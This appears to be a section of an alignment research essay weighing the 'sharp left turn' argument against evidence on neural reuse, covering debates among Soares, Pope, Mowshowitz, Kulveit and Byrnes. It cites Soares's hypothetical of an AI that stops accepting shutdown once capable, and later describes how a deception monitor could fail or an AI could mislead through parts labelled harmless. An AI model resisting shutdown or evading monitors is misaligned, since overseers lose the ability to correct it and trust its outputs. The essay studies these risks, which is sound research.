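The differences between brains and trained networks bear on one step of the sharp left turn argument, and the evidence about neural reuse bears on another. Soares tells a story and doesn't list premises, but his argument about interpretability comes to something like this:

1. Human ancestors made a leap in ability.
2. The leap reorganized their cognition so much that earlier knowledge of their brains would no longer have helped.
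3. AI systems will make a comparable leap.
4. Therefore, what researchers learn about the inside of an AI before its leap will not help them afterward.

Few people dispute that humans made a leap in capability, but there is disagreement about how sudden it was. Soares points out that humans, using machines, fly much faster and higher than other animals and carry much more cargo. The reorganization premise and the comparison premise are more doubtful.

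The conclusion follows only if "comparable" refers to changes inside the system as well as the gain in ability. An AI could gain as much ability as humans did while its internal workings changed far less, or far more.

Neural reuse bears only on the reorganization premise. The discovery that reading uses old visual cortex is not evidence about whether an AI will make a leap. If the reorganization premise were false, the argument would lose its one historical example, which Soares offered only as an illustration, but the conclusion could still be true. For example, developers could still make old findings useless by switching to a new architecture.

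### How far reuse counts against reorganization

In nearly every case, a brain map made before the change would have led researchers to roughly the right tissue afterward. Sometimes it would also have helped with the code, as with the mouth postures that a monkey's motor cortex specifies. It would usually have failed on content, because it could not have included written words, theorems or sentences. This is good evidence against the strong version of Soares's claim, in which old knowledge doesn't help, but almost none against the weak version, in which it helps but isn't enough.

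The brain studies make old maps look more useful than they would be to Soares's imager, because the researchers had labelled examples that the imager would lack. Amalric and Dehaene knew which statement each mathematician was hearing, and Woo and his colleagues knew when people were looking at a former partner. With such examples, researchers can train a new decoder and need the old map only to decide where to apply it. The overseers of an AI that might deceive them are in a worse position, because they can ask it to pretend to deceive someone but can't be sure that pretence looks the same inside the network as real deception.

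### Culture as a way around a limit of evolution

The best-known criticism of the comparison premise is *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, a 2023 post by the AI researcher Quintin Pope. He argues that the human leap had a cause that AI development lacks.

Most of what an animal learns disappears when it dies, but cumulative culture preserves part of what people learn. Pope roughly estimates the effect. A brain that updates twice a second for 20 years makes about 1.2 billion updates in a generation, while natural selection makes one. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn survives in their culture, it would accumulate information about 100,000 times as fast as genes do.

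The estimate assumes that an update to a brain is worth as much as an update to a species' genes. Nobody has measured this, though Pope thinks the brain update is probably worth more. Even if the estimate is a thousand times too high, culture would still be 100 times as fast as genetic evolution. On this account, brains improved smoothly, and the leap came when culture began to preserve what they learned.

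AI developers lose far less learning than evolution did, because they put most of their computing power into one large model instead of millions of short-lived ones. Each new model starts from random weights, but it uses far more computation than the one before. If each model uses ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together used only about 11 percent as much as the newest one, so developers would gain little by recovering that work. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn*, a post from September 2025, puts Pope's point in terms of slack, meaning the vast amount of discarded learning that evolution could exploit and that current training lacks.

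Pope argues that to repeat the human leap by the same mechanism, developers would have to create, inside the AI, a learning process whose objective left out human values. They would then have to give it about a billion times as much optimization as the training process around it and let it run unsupervised. He compares evolution to a car company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, a mistake that teaches other carmakers almost nothing.

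Pope does think AI could advance very quickly in other ways, for instance if AIs took over AI research or gathered their own training data. He expects most alignment techniques to keep working after such advances, with some engineering to adapt them. However, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* makes a major exception for interpretability. Convolutional networks and transformers need different interpretability techniques, and Pope expects their internal circuits to differ too. In a later comment, Pope explains that his optimism about controlling AI depends on training methods that use a network's internal values to adjust it, and has almost nothing to do with understanding the network's parts. These methods work even if nobody knows what the values mean.

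Someone could therefore accept everything Pope argues about evolution and still expect old maps to fail. The experiments that transferred directions between language models suggest he was too pessimistic about models of similar design, but they didn't test an entirely new architecture.

### Is the human leap evidence at all?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replied to Pope in October 2023. He asked readers to imagine a history in which civilization developed steadily over millions of years and people consciously tried to spread their genes. He argued that anyone who saw that history would worry less about AI, so our actual history must be a reason to worry more.

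Mowshowitz also thought Pope's conditions were too strict. He argued that an inner learning process only has to be better than the outer process at what counts. It doesn't need a billionfold advantage, and it doesn't matter whether anyone created it deliberately. He thought the two routes to rapid progress that Pope accepts closely resemble culture. He compared AIs that improve AI training to people who work out how to teach others, and AIs that seek out new data to people who write textbooks for their children.

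Soares treats the human leap as evidence of a general tendency in optimization. Pope replied that this works only if the leap would have been unlikely without such a tendency. He thinks culture made the leap nearly certain either way, in which case it is no evidence for the tendency, and he regards Mowshowitz's alternative history as close to impossible. He also argues that the same cause can have different effects in evolution and AI development. For example, more optimization leads to more progress in both, but this implies that current trends will continue in AI development, while in evolution it implies a leap once culture releases an enormous amount of stored-up learning.

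Mowshowitz's and Pope's positions are more compatible than they look. Suppose a leap was certain if the general tendency exists and 99 percent likely if it doesn't. Someone who gave the tendency a 50 percent probability would have ruled it out if no leap had occurred, but the leap raises their probability only to 50.3 percent. Mowshowitz is right that the leap is evidence for the tendency, and if the 99 percent figure is correct, Pope is right that it counts for almost nothing. If the figure were 50 percent instead, the leap would raise the probability of the tendency to 67 percent.

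Mowshowitz accepted part of this in his response. If the human leap was bound to happen, he wrote, people should stop citing it and discuss the mechanisms that made it inevitable. He thought they cited it because most people don't find those mechanisms obvious until they see what happened.

### Doubts about the cultural explanation

A few days after Mowshowitz's reply, AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit challenged the history itself, arguing that nobody understands the rise of human culture well enough to be as confident as Pope.

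Kulveit's main objection is that animals pass on more than genes. They teach their young, imitate one another, send hormonal signals to embryos and alter the environment their offspring will live in, as beavers do by building dams. In parts of the monkey's frontal and parietal cortex, about 10 percent of neurons fire both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another animal perform it. Kulveit considers this a great deal of machinery for learning by imitation. If passing on more knowledge was so valuable and many species already had the means, it is odd that none exploited the advantage before humans did.

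A commenter answered that these channels are far weaker than speech and don't allow improvements to build up over generations. This seems a fair defence of Pope's description of culture, but it doesn't explain why only humans crossed the threshold.

Kulveit suggests that culture might instead have mattered mostly as a second kind of evolution, in which ideas spread, varied and competed across many brains. That process led to the use of fire, symbolic communication and trade. He also suggests that the human leap might have depended on one lucky discovery. He imagines a world in which any human ancestor who repeats a certain sequence of 128 bits gains a 50 percent advantage in fitness. In that world, our ancestors could have been able to pass on far longer sequences before anyone hit on that one. A leap of this kind would be much more sudden than one that followed from better transmission,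 and AI systems might stumble on something similar.

Evidence from living humans can't easily settle the matter. Kulveit estimates that culture has been shaping human genes for about ten thousand generations, so a trait that stands out in people today may be a result of the leap rather than its cause. Similarly, chihuahuas are much more harmless than wolves, but that doesn't mean their ancestors became pets because they were already unusually harmless.

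Kulveit makes it harder to claim that a leap was 99 percent certain without any general tendency. He doesn't offer a better estimate, and he is also sceptical of people who draw strong opposite conclusions from human evolution. After the exchange, the comparison premise is neither proven nor refuted, and it has little support from history.

### Soares on culture

Soares doesn't think the leap happened mainly in the genes, and he mentions twice in his follow-up post that much of what humans can do accumulated in their culture. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors. Soares argues that if an AI gained most of its new abilities in some other way, as humans did through textbooks, its developers might not be able to use gradient descent to correct its behaviour.

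These remarks fit awkwardly with the reorganization premise. If people's abilities grew mainly because they had better books, their brains didn't need much reorganization. An AI that improved by writing notes and reading them back could keep the same weights, and a map of how those weights work would be as accurate as before, though it still wouldn't show what the notes were about. Growth through culture therefore fits the weak version of Soares's claim better than the strong one.

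### Byrnes's reconstruction

Steven Byrnes, whose theory divides the brain into learning and steering parts, rebuilt the analogy in January 2025 without relying on natural selection. He agrees with Pope that evolution differs too much from AI training to support detailed predictions. But he thinks passing ideas on is only half of what made culture powerful, and that Pope left out the other half, which is picking out the good ideas and continuing to build on them.

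Byrnes's example is a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them new data. AlphaZero, an AI, also taught itself chess, but it could use the rules to determine who had won, whereas the mathematicians had only their own sense of which ideas were coherent. Byrnes calls this sense discernment, and it also works in subjects such as economics or philosophy that have no clear test of success like checkmate. He judged that the AI models available in January 2025 could not yet accumulate knowledge in this open-ended way. That judgement is now old, but his argument requires only that some AI will eventually be able to do so.

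In Byrnes's version, a designer called Ev creates humans 100,000 years ago. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and a set of innate drives that should lead them to survive and have children. She tests them in Africa, adjusts the design until they behave as she hoped, and goes away. When she comes back in 2025, they are taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them and exploring imaginary worlds on video screens. Ev stands for the programmers of a future AI, the brain's design stands for their code, and a human lifetime stands for a training run.

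This avoids Pope's main objection because it no longer compares natural selection with a training procedure. It also makes the leap look less like a one-time event. Byrnes expects that if Ev went away for another 100,000 years, she would be even more surprised when she returned, since people keep changing their own circumstances. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* treats his account as a way to reconcile the two sides.

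Byrnes's version also doesn't rely on the reorganization premise. People in 2025 have basically the same kind of brain that Ev designed, so her plans would still be accurate. She is surprised by how people behave after thousands of years of accumulated learning. Evidence of neural reuse can't count against this argument, because it already assumes that the brain's design stayed the same.

Ev's plans correspond to the code that trains a network, whereas an interpretability map describes what a network has learned. Ev's equivalent of that map would be a record of the concepts in one adult's brain 100,000 years ago. Much of that record, such as the concepts of food, faces and danger, might still apply to people now, but it would contain nothing about video games.

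The weakest part of the story is that Ev leaves. Byrnes acknowledges that AI developers can watch a system while it runs, inspect its internal activity and intervene. He considers this much more important than any amount of testing beforehand, because nobody can predict what a system will do with ideas it hasn't had yet. But he isn't confident that people would keep up with the system. A monitor built on old knowledge would help Ev most if she stayed to update it.

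### Goals can fail without reorganization

Soares's more famous claim, that an AI's alignment will not generalize along with its capabilities, does not depend on any reorganization. Soares gives the example of an AI trained in games and simulations that learns to accept shutdown and give good answers to moral questions. Once its abilities generalize, it stops accepting shutdown because it now understands what it would lose.

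In this story, the AI's old circuits can stay intact and unchanged, just as old human drives such as hunger and sexual desire largely stayed in place while people's behaviour changed. Soares adds that clever people often want more accurate beliefs but show no desire to replace their enjoyment of food with calculations about reproduction.

Critics dispute what this parallel shows without claiming that the drives changed. The writer Kaj Sotala argues that natural selection favoured particular traits, such as wanting sex and caring for children, and that people still have those traits. He notes that parents limited family size long before modern contraception, so contraception continues an old pattern. Pope objects that each person learns afresh, which makes ancient and modern people like two systems trained on different data. Their differences therefore don't show what happens when a single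 trained system meets a new situation.

The brain evidence doesn't show whether Sotala or Soares is right, because they agree about which circuits survived and disagree about what those circuits should have achieved. On Sotala's view, the persistence of old drives is mildly reassuring, because a system kept pursuing what its designer built in. Soares's view makes that persistence the problem, since what got built in was never the designer's real goal.

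### New concepts in old places

Soares could accept every finding about neural reuse and still say that his imager couldn't interpret the images. He expects an AI's concepts to quickly become unreadable, and knowing which part of the network does the planning doesn't help much if the plan consists of ideas that no earlier system had. This is his best reply to the brain evidence, because the old maps did worst on content.

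New concepts can cause trouble even when they only divide an old concept into several. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong calls this model splintering and gives a simple example in an exchange with Soares. An image classifier is trained on pictures of faces with words written on them, and the word always matches the expression. It is then shown a smiling face with "SAD" written on it. Nothing in training determined whether its label "happy" refers to the expression or the word.

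A decoder can go wrong in the same way. Suppose researchers find a direction that is active whenever an AI expects its user to be satisfied, and label it "the user is satisfied". At first, users are satisfied only when the AI's work is good. Later, the AI can produce bad work that looks good. The direction may still track satisfaction perfectly, but researchers who rely on it as a sign of good work would now be mistaken.

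One idea about content, from the researcher John Wentworth, is that the world largely determines which concepts are useful, so any capable mind will arrive at many of the same ones. If so, people might learn to recognize those concepts even in an unfamiliar mind. Soares doubts that this is true in the way Wentworth needs, but he sees some hope in the idea and thinks it addresses the real problem. The evidence that separately trained language models share much of their code gives the idea modest support, but that evidence concerns concepts people already have, and Soares is worried about concepts they lack.

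### When a part keeps its old label

When an old mechanism takes on a new role, a decoder attached to it can go on producing sensible readings that are wrong. A decoder reading the monkeys' distance neurons would still have produced plausible distances after those neurons began to handle prices. Replacement doesn't create this danger, because a decoder attached to the replaced mechanism would probably produce nothing or nonsense, and somebody might notice.

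Researchers might test a monitor that flags passages in which an AI seems to be misleading someone. Out of 1,000 passages, it flags 20, and 18 of them really are misleading. After further training, the AI also uses the internal direction that the monitor detects to write dialogue for dishonest characters in novels. The monitor now flags another 80 passages, all fiction, so only 18 of its 100 alarms are correct. If the researchers repeat the test with the original 1,000 passages, which include no fiction, they will get the same result and conclude that the monitor still works.

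The opposite error is more dangerous: the AI might begin to mislead people using a part of the network that researchers had labelled harmless. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* mentions a real case in which labels proved unreliable, although it didn't involve deception. Researchers studied attention heads, components that move information from one token to another, and found some that copied a name to the place where the model needed it. When they disabled these heads, others that hadn't normally seemed to copy names began to do so. An accurate list of what each head normally did would therefore not have identified all the heads that someone would need to disable to stop the model from copying names.

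In that case the role changed within moments and without any training. The brain has no exact equivalent, but some children develop language networks in the right hemisphere after damage to the left, which shows that a part of the brain can sometimes take on a role other than its usual one.

To detect a change in a part's role, researchers have to alter its activity and check whether the behaviour changes as the part's label predicts. Ward and colleagues did this with the direction for backtracking, which looked similar in the base model and the reasoning model but caused backtracking in only one of them. But they had to know which behaviour to look for, and researchers wouldn't know that if the new behaviour were unfamiliar.

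Reuse is therefore more favorable to researchers who can keep checking their maps than to an unattended monitor, but Soares's scenario leaves little time for checking.

### How much the brain evidence should change anyone's mind

Brain evidence can still affect what we expect of AI if learning systems in general tend to reuse existing parts. Reuse in brains could instead come from constraints specific to evolution, such as the need for every ancestor to have a working brain. Both explanations predict a lot of reuse in brains, so finding it doesn't favour either much.

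Bayes' rule gives a way to put a number on this. Suppose someone considers the two explanations equally likely at the start. They think that researchers would find reuse in brains with probability 0.95 if it were general, and with probability 0.80 if only evolution forced it. These values are only illustrations. Once researchers find reuse, the probability that it is general becomes

(0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.80 × 0.5) = 0.475 / 0.875 ≈ 0.54.

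All the research on reading, number and language would have moved this person from 50 percent to 54 percent, because the size of the shift depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, 0.95 to 0.80, which is about 1.19. Pope's argument about the human leap has the same form, with a ratio of almost exactly 1.

More cases of the same kind would help only if they were independent. Thirteen independent findings, each with a ratio of 1.19, would raise the probability to about 90 percent. But the cases in human brains are far from independent, because they come from a single species and are all affected by the same constraints on wiring and energy. If those constraints explain why reading reuses old cortex, they probably explain the other cases too. Researchers looking for reuse are also more likely to report it than its absence, which raises both probabilities and moves the ratio closer to 1.

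The brain evidence has even less effect on the question that matters for safety, which is whether an old map of an AI would remain useful, because general reuse wouldn't guarantee that. Suppose the person thinks the map would remain useful with probability 0.6 if reuse is general and 0.4 if it isn't. The evidence would then raise their overall probability of a useful map from 50 percent to 0.54 × 0.6 + 0.46 × 0.4, or about 51 percent.

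Different starting numbers would give different results, but reasonable ones are unlikely to make the brain evidence decisive. To move from even odds to 90 percent in one step, the person would have to believe that brains were nine times as likely to reuse circuits if reuse is general as they were if only evolution forced it. That isn't credible, because so many causes specific to evolution would lead brains to reuse circuits.

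Stronger evidence would come from systems for which the two explanations predict different results. Trained networks are one example, because they have no ancestors that had to survive, no genome and almost no physical limits on their wiring. Suppose the probability of finding reuse in such a network is 0.9 if reuse is general and 0.3 if only evolution forces it. One clear finding of reuse would then raise the person's estimate from 54 to 78 percent, much more than all the brain studies did.

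The experiments on word recognition and backtracking are a start, but they suggest a third explanation, because both gave further training to a network that was already trained. Perhaps any process that starts with a working system reuses that system's parts, whether through evolution, schooling or fine-tuning. That would help researchers who map a model and then fine-tune it, but it wouldn't help with a successor trained from random weights.
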